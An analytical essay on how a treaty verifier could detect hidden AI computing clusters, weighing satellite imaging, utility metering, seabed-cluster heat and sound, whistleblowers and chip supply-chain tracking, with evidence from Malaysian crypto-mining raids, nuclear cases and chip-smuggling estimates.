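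If physical detection fails at this scale, searchers are left with documents and people. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips would fill 10,000 facilities of 100 chips each. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Small facilities have few employees and attract little attention.

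Epoch AI's progress shows how much easier it is to search for the largest data centers first. According to 404 Media, its list of data centers covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, and that share has since roughly tripled. The list still has only 96 sites. If each site held 100 H100e, their combined capacity would be less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's.

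### Clymer's classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test on real buildings, that of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. They report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample. It missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A note in Clymer's data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

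Four misses are weak evidence that detection fails below about 10 MW, because a classifier that could recognize half of all small data centers would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might begin to succeed at 4 MW or only at 9 MW. The results fit the argument about cooling equipment, but they fit a detection floor of 5 MW equally well.

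The successes above 10 MW are also hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. A program that recognizes three data centers out of four has a 6 percent chance of recognizing all of them in a set of ten, and practically no chance in a set of a hundred. Clymer could only test the program on data centers whose location and power he knew, and a site that nobody has written about may look different.

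More importantly, Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-positive rate. A program that labeled every building a data center would also find every site above 10 MW. Clymer's program does not do this, since it missed four sites, but a verifier would need to know how many warehouses and factories it flags to judge whether it would be useful for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single open study. They think one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest detectable size. With more effort, someone might find smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. They are even less certain about deliberate concealment, which they think could protect facilities well above 10 MW.

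The 10 MW figure is therefore a rough estimate. The case for a detection floor somewhere in the megawatt range is stronger, because it depends mostly on what cooling equipment looks like and not on Clymer's four misses. At 100 kW the case is stronger still, because the cluster would use the same kind of air conditioner as an ordinary shop, and better cameras would not help tell the two apart.

### One site among a million buildings

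Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a million commercial buildings and that one of them contains a hidden AI cluster. A detector gives the wrong answer for 1 percent of buildings, whether or not they contain a cluster. It has a 99 percent chance of flagging the guilty building, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. In the formula given earlier, the base rate *b* is 0.000001, the detection rate *s* is 0.99 and the false-alarm rate *f* is 0.01. The share of correct alarms is

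0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.00999999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The detector is right about 99 percent of buildings, and nearly all of its alarms are wrong.

An alarm still multiplies the odds that a building contains diverted compute by *s*/*f*, or 99, raising them from one in a million to about one in 10,000. A second alarm, from an equally accurate test with independent errors, would raise them to about one in 100, and a third would make them about even.

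In practice, the final check has to be an inspection. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public reports to be most useful when combined with visits to suspect sites. A team that can visit two buildings a day needs about 20 years of working days to check 10,000 alarms and ten weeks to check 100. Below the detection floor, a tip about where to look is more useful than a better camera because it reduces the number of candidate buildings. If customs records or an informant narrow the search to an industrial district with 1,000 buildings, the same detector produces only about ten false alarms.

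A verifier may not be allowed to make even 100 visits. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1963, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union worried that inspections would be used for spying, and the two governments disagreed about how many to allow. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each government based its number on a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, rather than on the advice of technical experts. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI treaty could similarly set a limit at the size that satellites can monitor and have no rules for anything smaller.

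### Illicit cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining seems to contradict this view. Miners earn new coins by running specialized computers day and night, which turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. Utilities and police have found many small mines in ordinary buildings.

Malaysia is the best-documented case. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, found electricity being stolen for cryptocurrency mining at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. Yunus and Yusof, in *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms*, put the losses at RM4.57 billion, which the German broadcaster DW gives as more than $1 billion. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports a separate police count of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid.

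A modern mining machine typically draws about 3 kW, so the machines found in an average raid drew only about 75 kW. Three recent cases were of similar size. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes 71 machines at four premises. Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026) covers a single operation. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that officials inspected two houses where they suspected thefts worth RM34,000 a month. The table's power figures are rough estimates that assume 3 kW per machine or, for the houses, an electricity price of half a ringgit per kWh. The last column uses the rated 1,275 W per H100, including its share of the server.

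| Case | Machines | Estimated load | H100s with the same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average raid, 2022 to May 2026 | 25 | 75 kW | 60 |
| Johor, average per premises | 18 | 53 kW | 40 |
| Teluk Intan, whole operation | 75 | 225 kW | 175 |
| Two houses, average per house | Not reported | 47 kW | 35 |

Most of these loads are below 100 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten think that neither a building's exterior nor its power use would reveal a data center that small, yet the authorities found thousands of these loads.

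TNB seems to have caught the miners mainly because they were stealing electricity. It has installed meters on the local transformers that supply groups of customers. If a transformer delivers much more electricity than the customers' own meters record, somebody downstream is probably bypassing a meter. The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* calls these differences "energy gaps" and explains that TNB uses them to uncover theft. Electricity that is metered and paid for creates no gap, so this method would not detect diverted AI chips whose owner pays the bill.

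Better meters seem to have helped detect theft. In Malay Mail's *Surge in power theft cases reflects better tech, not more crime* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof says theft cases among customers with smart meters rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. He credits the new technology, though an increase in theft would also have raised the numbers. Few of these cases can have been mines, because the 5,133 cases over five years cost TNB RM41 million, or about RM8,000 each, while the average mining site in the parliamentary figures cost it RM330,000.

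Some of the other clues do not depend on theft. Fadillah says officers use drones and handheld thermal devices to look for excessive heat at premises they already suspect. Ngo (2025), in *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity*, cites a Bloomberg report that some investigations began when neighbors complained about strange bird sounds, which were recordings the miners played to cover the noise of their machines. AI servers also produce heat and noise, so a neighbor might notice them even if their owner paid for all the electricity. None of these reports gives the number of mines found through heat or noise, and all three cases in the table involved suspected theft.

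So the Malaysian cases do not show whether a utility can find a small load from its size alone, and utilities in other countries may have done so. Detection depends largely on the building. A steady 47 kW comes to about 34,000 kWh a month, dozens of times what an ordinary household uses. A smart meter would record this even if the customer paid in full, and a utility could find such houses by sorting its customers by consumption. In a supermarket or an office block, the same 47 kW would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compare a 100 kW facility only with commercial customers, so they may underestimate how easily a utility could find one in a house.

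Malaysia's experience also suggests that a search can miss a lot. The reported losses from 2020 to August 2025 average about RM800 million a year. In May 2026, after thousands of raids, the deputy energy minister still put the annual loss at RM700 million. The authorities evidently failed to find many mines, or new ones soon replaced those they closed. At half a ringgit per kWh, RM700 million pays for 1.4 TWh, which is a steady load of 160 MW spread over many houses and shops. That is slightly more than the IT power of 100,000 H100s.

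The Malaysian authorities have advantages that a treaty verifier would lack. The power utility TNB owns the meters, the police can enter buildings, and neighbors and landlords know whom to call. A foreign inspector would need the host government's permission to use these advantages, and a government that was hiding the chips itself would have reason to refuse.

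## The view that a state could hide a large cluster

On this view, a large cluster is sure to be visible only if its builder isn't trying to hide it. Epoch AI could measure Horinger and Eagle Mountain because their owners made no effort to hide them. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could keep permits and electricity records secret, silence the press, and put the computers underground or in a building that looks like a factory.

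Koopmanschap and Barten hold a cautious version of this view. They rate each search method once for an ordinary owner and once for an owner who actively conceals the site. They conclude that, with concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, which would draw roughly 10 to 150 MW. They still expect the larger size to be difficult to hide, and chip production records would limit how big a hidden cluster could get. They give no probabilities, so a verifier cannot tell from their work how often a search would fail.

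Scher and Thiergart compare a cluster drawing 130 MW with the output of naval reactors, which suggests that a state with nuclear-powered ships already knows how to build a compact power plant of about the right size. A cluster with its own reactor would not appear in the grid's records, but the site would release about three times as much heat as the same cluster on grid power. A reactor turns at most about a third of its heat into electricity, so generating 130 MW produces at least 260 MW of waste heat. The computers release another 130 MW, for a total of about 390 MW.

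The sea could absorb all of that heat without visible cooling equipment, so some researchers have suggested that a state might hide a cluster there.

### A cluster on the seabed

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100e under water, and whether anyone would notice. An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Seawater cools the capsules, so there are no chillers or cooling towers, which are what analysts look for first on land.

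Existing underwater data centers are far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would need 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers without GPUs off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, on 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan, and its partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues divide the 100,000 H100e cluster among 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, which is more power than anyone has verifiably put in one underwater capsule. The capsules would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

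A thermal satellite would look for warm water at the surface. How much the water warms depends on how much of it flows past to carry the heat away:

temperature rise = *P* / (*c* × *v* × *w* × *d*)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *c* the energy that warms a cubic meter of water by one degree (about 4.18 million joules), *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *d* the depth of water through which the heat mixes. Teague and colleagues apply this to a 150 MW cluster, 300 meters wide, in nearly still water moving at 0.005 meters per second. If the heat mixes through all 35 meters of water, the water warms by 0.68 °C. If summer layering confines the heat to 10 meters, it warms by about 2.4 °C. Sea surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins, so either increase would stand out.

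The signal fades quickly in moving water. A current ten times as fast, still only 5 cm per second, would reduce the two figures to 0.07 and 0.24 °C. Teague and colleagues conclude that a satellite would probably miss the cluster along most open coasts. A real plume would have warmer patches than the formula, which spreads the heat evenly, but Landsat-8 could miss them because its thermal pixels are 100 meters wide and clouds often block its view. SatVu's HotSat-2 takes much sharper images, but its camera works in a part of the infrared that does not allow the usual water vapor correction needed for accurate sea temperatures. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant has an output of about 5,900 MW and discharges its heat at a single point on the surface.

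Underwater microphones would work slightly better. The cluster's transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the hum. A state's territorial sea extends 22 km from its coast, so the verifier would need permission or a covert operation to place the sensor. The hum would also be hard to attribute, because ships' generators, offshore platforms, pumping stations and wind farms all produce the same tone. By the study's estimates, the whole cluster would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine. An analyst who heard the hum would still need a sonar survey to identify the source. A small robotic submarine could map the area in a few passes, but an alert host would probably notice it.

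Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect the cluster while it is operating. Daylight fades within a few meters to tens of meters of seawater, and a submerged object returns almost no radar signal. Both are much more useful during construction, which involves shipyards and ships. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and the capsules need similar pressure hulls. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle cables heavy enough to power the cluster. Merchant ships broadcast their positions by radio, and radar can still find a ship that switches off its transmitter. Authorities already combine these broadcasts with radar to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

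Repairs would bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A run on 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would be interrupted about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but someone has to clean or reseat faulty optical connections by hand, and in current designs that means raising the whole capsule. A state could avoid this by installing a lot of spare equipment, but that would be very expensive and take a long time.

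Teague and colleagues think that a cluster could stay completely hidden while operating, but that a verifier who watches ships and shipyards would be more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance. The verifier might still miss a cable laid before the agreement took effect or as part of normal commercial work.

Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely choice than an underground site or a disguised building on land. Technicians can reach servers in a mine or cavern on foot, and the digging may pass for ordinary civil works. A building disguised as a factory needs no unusual ships, and its deliveries and staff look normal. They accept that land sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but think the difficulty of hiding marine construction outweighs this. Their calculations cover only the seabed, so the ranking is a judgment, and the best-studied hiding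 place is one that a competent government would probably avoid.

On land, heat is still evidence of a cluster, but it is weaker evidence when the cluster is disguised. Rock conducts heat slowly, so fans or pumps would have to bring an underground cluster's heat to the surface, where a thermal camera might detect it. An analyst would still have to recognize that the heat was out of place. Mines have ventilation shafts and many factories release tens of megawatts of heat, so a warm vent is weak evidence unless something else has already drawn attention to the site.

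### People who know about the site

If satellites missed a cluster, the evidence of it would often come from a person. Wasil and colleagues name employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers, and each group sees things that satellite images don't show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists eight ways to uncover or deter covert AI projects in order of priority, starting with whistleblowers, then intelligence gathering, then interviews with researchers and officials.

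The more people understand a secret project, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one in 1,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government. If 100 people understand the project, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 10 percent. If 1,000 do, it is 63 percent. A large site like Abilene needs thousands of builders, though most of them would not need to know what they were building.

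Researchers are harder to hide. Scher suggests that there are perhaps tens of thousands of people whose work is relevant to leading AI models, and that the skills needed to advance the field are rare. Intelligence agencies could study a group this small, and might notice if a number of its members changed jobs at once and stopped publishing. But Scher also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, possibly all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A covert project would then need fewer people, which would lower the risk of one of them betraying it.

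Rewards and protection could encourage informants. Scher's model is the whistleblower program of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum is more relevant to a hidden cluster because a technician at a secret military site may face prison or worse, whereas an SEC informant usually has some legal protection. The technician would also have little use for a large payment without a way to leave the country.

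Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The convention lets member states demand short-notice inspections of any facility, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever demanded one. Scher includes lie detectors as well, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all personnel.

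### Several methods over many months

A verifier needs only one method to work. Suppose that satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

and the chance of detection is 87.5 percent. This is why many researchers recommend using several methods together even when each one is unreliable.

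Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a government that disguises its buildings well probably also guards its communications and vets its staff. Suppose that half of the governments that cheat are careful and half are careless, and that each method has a 20 percent chance of catching a careful government and an 80 percent chance of catching a careless one. One method alone still catches half of cheaters on average, but three methods together now catch only 74 percent.

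| Assumption | One method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 50% | 87.5% |
| Half of governments careful, half careless | 50% | 74% |
| All three succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |
| Careful government only | 20% | 49% |

The last row matters most to treaty negotiators because the governments most likely to attempt a secret cluster may also be the most careful. Even against these governments, using three weak methods more than doubles the chance of detection, but it also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites and inspectors follow up every alarm, they will visit about 30 of every 1,000 candidate sites.

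Long construction also helps the verifier. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a large data center takes 18 to 30 months to build. If a site has a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the total chance is 60 percent over 18 months and 79 percent over 30, but only 19 percent over the four months that xAI reportedly needed for Colossus. These figures assume that each month's chance is independent. A disguise that works one month will probably work the next, so the real totals are probably lower. A government could also finish building before it signs an agreement, although analysts could still search archived satellite images for signs of construction.

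### How hidden nuclear sites came to light

Governments have hidden large industrial facilities before, most often for nuclear weapons, and international inspectors have a poor record of finding such facilities unaided. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear weapons program, which came to light only in 1991. The inspections had concentrated on sites and materials that governments declared, and inspectors gained much wider access only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

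*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* concludes that the IAEA unofficially learns of suspect locations mainly from national intelligence agencies, and perhaps also from whistleblowers. It says these tips seem irreplaceable. An AI treaty organization would probably depend on such tips too, which would be awkward if the agency with the best information belonged to a rival of the accused state.

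Two later cases resemble the land sites that Teague and colleagues worry about. According to American intelligence officials, Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, inside a plain building that hid its shape. Analysts had seen the building from above but were not sure what it was until they got photographs of the interior in 2007. Israel bombed the reactor that September, shortly before it could have begun operating. Syria denied that the building housed a reactor.

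Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. No enrichment had taken place there by then. Satellite images showed work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and American officials said they had been following it for years.

These cases support both sides. Intelligence agencies exposed a disguised reactor and the underground plant at Fordow before either went into operation. But the reactor took about six years to expose, and Fordow became public about three years after work resumed. A large data center can go from concept to operation in less time than that, and 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in four days. A hidden cluster that took as long to find might already have finished its most important work.

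The known cases make detection look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the sites that have stayed secret. Nuclear work is also easier to recognize than a computing cluster. Allison and Herzog point out that enriching uranium or separating plutonium requires large visible plants or produces detectable emissions, while assembling the weapon can happen in a small laboratory. A large cluster is as large as an enrichment plant, but its heat is no different from that of other industries. Intelligence agencies can also report programs that don't exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of reports of weapons programs that inspectors never found.

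### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide despite a future agreement. The estimates are part of its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release in July. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, "not a prediction".

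The two governments in the scenario send new chips only to licensed customers and track down those already sold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects them to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent for anyone who wants to cheat.

The group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the plan competently. The median was 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

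One branch of the scenario uses a smaller project with about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. Applied to the same total, the supplement's range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

A quarter of one percent, or 500,000 H100e, would still be a huge installation by present standards, five times the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. It would need about 440 MW of IT power at Eagle Mountain's ratio of power to computing capacity, and more than 1 GW at Horinger's. By 2029, better chips would reduce the power needed, and dividing the chips among several sites would make each site smaller. Even so, under this estimate a state would have to hide far more heat than the Malaysian miners ever did at any one address.

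In the scenario, such a project is a manageable danger because the declared projects have so much more compute. About half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research, roughly 200 times what the covert project has. The plan also limits new algorithms more strictly than compute, because algorithms, unlike compute, can leak to a covert project. One reader objected that nothing would stop the secret researchers from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Whether they could do so depends on how much they can achieve with a small amount of compute. The group acknowledges that covert projects would be much more worrying if AI systems were already doing most of the research when the deal began.

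*Additional research for Plan A* says that somebody would very likely detect a covert project of 500,000 H100e, but it is less sure of this than of its conclusion for 2040. It is very confident that no such project exists by then, partly because the scenario includes good lie detectors and new ways to check what chips are doing, which nobody has yet shown to work. The paper also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Its numbers help show which assumptions matter, but they are not evidence that a state could hide 500,000 H100e or that a verifier would find them.

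### How much doubt a government will accept

No search can prove that a country has no hidden cluster, so each government has to decide how much doubt it can accept. Daley's example of such a judgment, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), is the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

People can also exploit uncertainty about concealment for political ends. During the later debates about a test ban, scientists knew that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. Daley notes that the method was real, but that its practical value depended on the rock, the construction work and any other traces the tester left. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulties and the consequences of being caught. People could argue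 about the seabed cluster in the same way, with one side pointing out that it might stay hidden forever and the other that the ships would probably reveal it.

More inspections would reduce the doubt, but they would also reveal more secrets. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which gives its rival more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Daley thinks negotiators should instead agree in advance on how large a violation they need to detect, with what probability and how soon. Timing is easy to overlook, but detection comes too late to serve as a warning if the hidden cluster has already trained a model and its owner has copied the model elsewhere.

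Daley also wants the parties to test detection methods together before they take firm positions, with the tests independently repeated and the uncertainty ranges published. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the comprehensive test ban's verification system. Daley doubts that an AI agreement could wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin before any treaty exists.

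## The view that tracking chips works better than searching for buildings

Only a few factories can make AI chips, while a building full of them may look like many other buildings. Supporters of this view would therefore track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that a verifier seldom has to search for one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, developed the idea as part of a system for checking compliance with rules on AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) included it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that begins monitoring at 16 H100s. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

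Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. First, they think a state that had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Second, a rule about data centers would cover too much, because by a 2024 estimate more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to uses other than AI, and some sites run classified government networks. Third, few factories make the chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction, and they think this monitoring might be enough within one country, where the owners are less determined to cheat than a rival state.

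### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and a handful of companies make the parts. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants run the process that most AI chips use. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of similar scale or quality.

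In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind that efficient AI training needs. Monitoring those plants is a much smaller job than checking the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW.

China is the main complication because it is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Foreign verifiers could count these reliably only with Chinese cooperation. Shavit expects that countries could detect each other's new chip plants by tracking sales of lithography machines. The draft treaty would stop production at any plant that its parties cannot monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret plant for leading AI chips today. They admit that this could change if weaker chips became dangerous enough to matter, but point out that a chip plant would still be bigger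 and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

### Following a chip from the factory

A *chain of custody* is an unbroken record of where a chip has been and who has held it. In outline, combining Shavit's scheme with the draft treaty, it would work like this:

1. Cameras watch the key machines at the plant, so the verifier knows how many wafers it makes. A wafer is a disc of silicon that carries many chips.
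2. The wafers travel securely to the plants that cut them up, test the chips and package them with memory. If anything goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. A server maker installs the chips and passes the servers on, again with a record of each transfer.
4. When the chips reach their final owner, the verifier enters their unique numbers in a directory under the owner's name.
5. The owner reports any later sale, loss or damage, and inspectors check the directory by asking to see a random sample of chips.

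The draft treaty would require owners to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, since someone might repair it. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities on this scale, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

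A lower threshold would not defeat this approach, but it would make the checks much more expensive. If *m* chips are missing and inspectors check a share *f* of all registered chips, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

Suppose an owner has registered 100,000 chips. If 1,000 are missing, inspectors who check about 300 chips have a 95 percent chance of discovering the loss. If only 16 are missing, they have to check about 17,000 for the same chance.

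The chips themselves could make this cheaper by helping to prove where they are. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be farther away than

distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. The method depends on the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

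*5G CATS* (2026) describes two steps toward tracking chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks, and Nvidia offers optional monitoring software. Such systems can report that a chip is outside its permitted region, but an exporter, regulator or inspector still has to act on the report. Scher and colleagues regard software on existing chips as a supplement at best, because owners could refuse to install it and a capable government could probably defeat it.

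Purchases of other equipment could provide a second way to trace diverted compute. The draft treaty would use the sales records of server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. It also counts network, power and cooling equipment as AI hardware, and would require owners to register both their chips and the connections between them.

Orders for switches and optical transceivers, which link servers at high speed, could show whether a buyer is joining many servers into one cluster, which a chip count can't. Orders for cooling equipment are less informative because hospitals and hotels buy the same chillers. Neither kind of order would help much in detecting two servers, which need little networking and no special cooling plant. This kind of evidence is also largely untested, and none of the smuggling accounts discussed below mentions an order for switches, transceivers or chillers.

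### Sixteen chips and ten megawatts

Sixteen H100s draw 16 to 20 kW. The ten-megawatt floor for satellite images corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, roughly 600 times as many. The treaty's drafters chose their threshold by asking how long an unregistered cluster would need for a forbidden training run. The time is

training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved).

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²² FLOP. If the chips achieve half of their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need

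10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or two years, to reach the ban. They need about a week to reach the monitored level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

A cluster just below ten megawatts could reach the banned amount of compute in little more than a day. Satellites would therefore be a poor way to enforce this treaty, even if they found every data center above that size. The table shows how the drafters rate satellite images and sales records for finding existing clusters, and when they expect governments to have registered clusters of each size.

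| H100e | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Sales records: foreign verifiers | Sales records: domestic authorities | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful | Very useful | Day 10 |
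| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Year 2 |

Most of the dates fall just before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. They are hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register clusters of every size above the threshold.

The ratings for sales records are also puzzling. The drafters think the records would be more useful to foreign verifiers than to domestic authorities for finding the smallest clusters, even though domestic authorities would have the complete records and foreign verifiers might see only samples. To find small clusters at home, the drafters put more trust in compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand in their chips, and undercover operations against illegal sellers. They expect a threshold of 16 H100s to be difficult to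 enforce. So sales records do not make old chips as easy to find in a cluster of 16 as in one of 10,000, although a chain of custody could cover new chips at either size.

### Known owners and known locations

Two figures seem to support tracking chips. Epoch AI knows the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that identified data centers contain only 15 percent.

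The 20.2 million figure probably counts H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes 660,000 H100e as roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100e. That is close to 20.2 million, given the rounding. The number of physical chips would be lower, since many newer chips count as more than one H100e.

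The location figure is out of date because Epoch AI's list of data centers now covers an estimated 46 percent. If the share with a known owner is still about 78 percent, the gap between the ownership and location figures has roughly halved in a year. Neither the old nor the new location figure measures what could be found with satellites alone, because Epoch AI began with the largest sites and usually learned of them from documents.

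Knowing who owns a chip is also of limited use. A company may own a million chips across dozens of sites, and a verifier who knows only the total would not notice if a few servers left one site.

Smuggled chips may not be listed under their real owner. In the ownership data, China has 1.12 million H100e. Epoch AI separately implies that China had bought legally or produced between 1.1 and 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. If these figures cover the same chips, the smuggled ones must be counted elsewhere, perhaps among the 3.36 million H100e with small or unknown owners.

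### How much smugglers have moved to China

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity. At Eagle Mountain's ratio of power to capacity, these chips would draw about 580 MW. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

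Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China combines two calculations. The first starts with public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up 89 percent of this total. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e.

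The second calculation starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each sells per year, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

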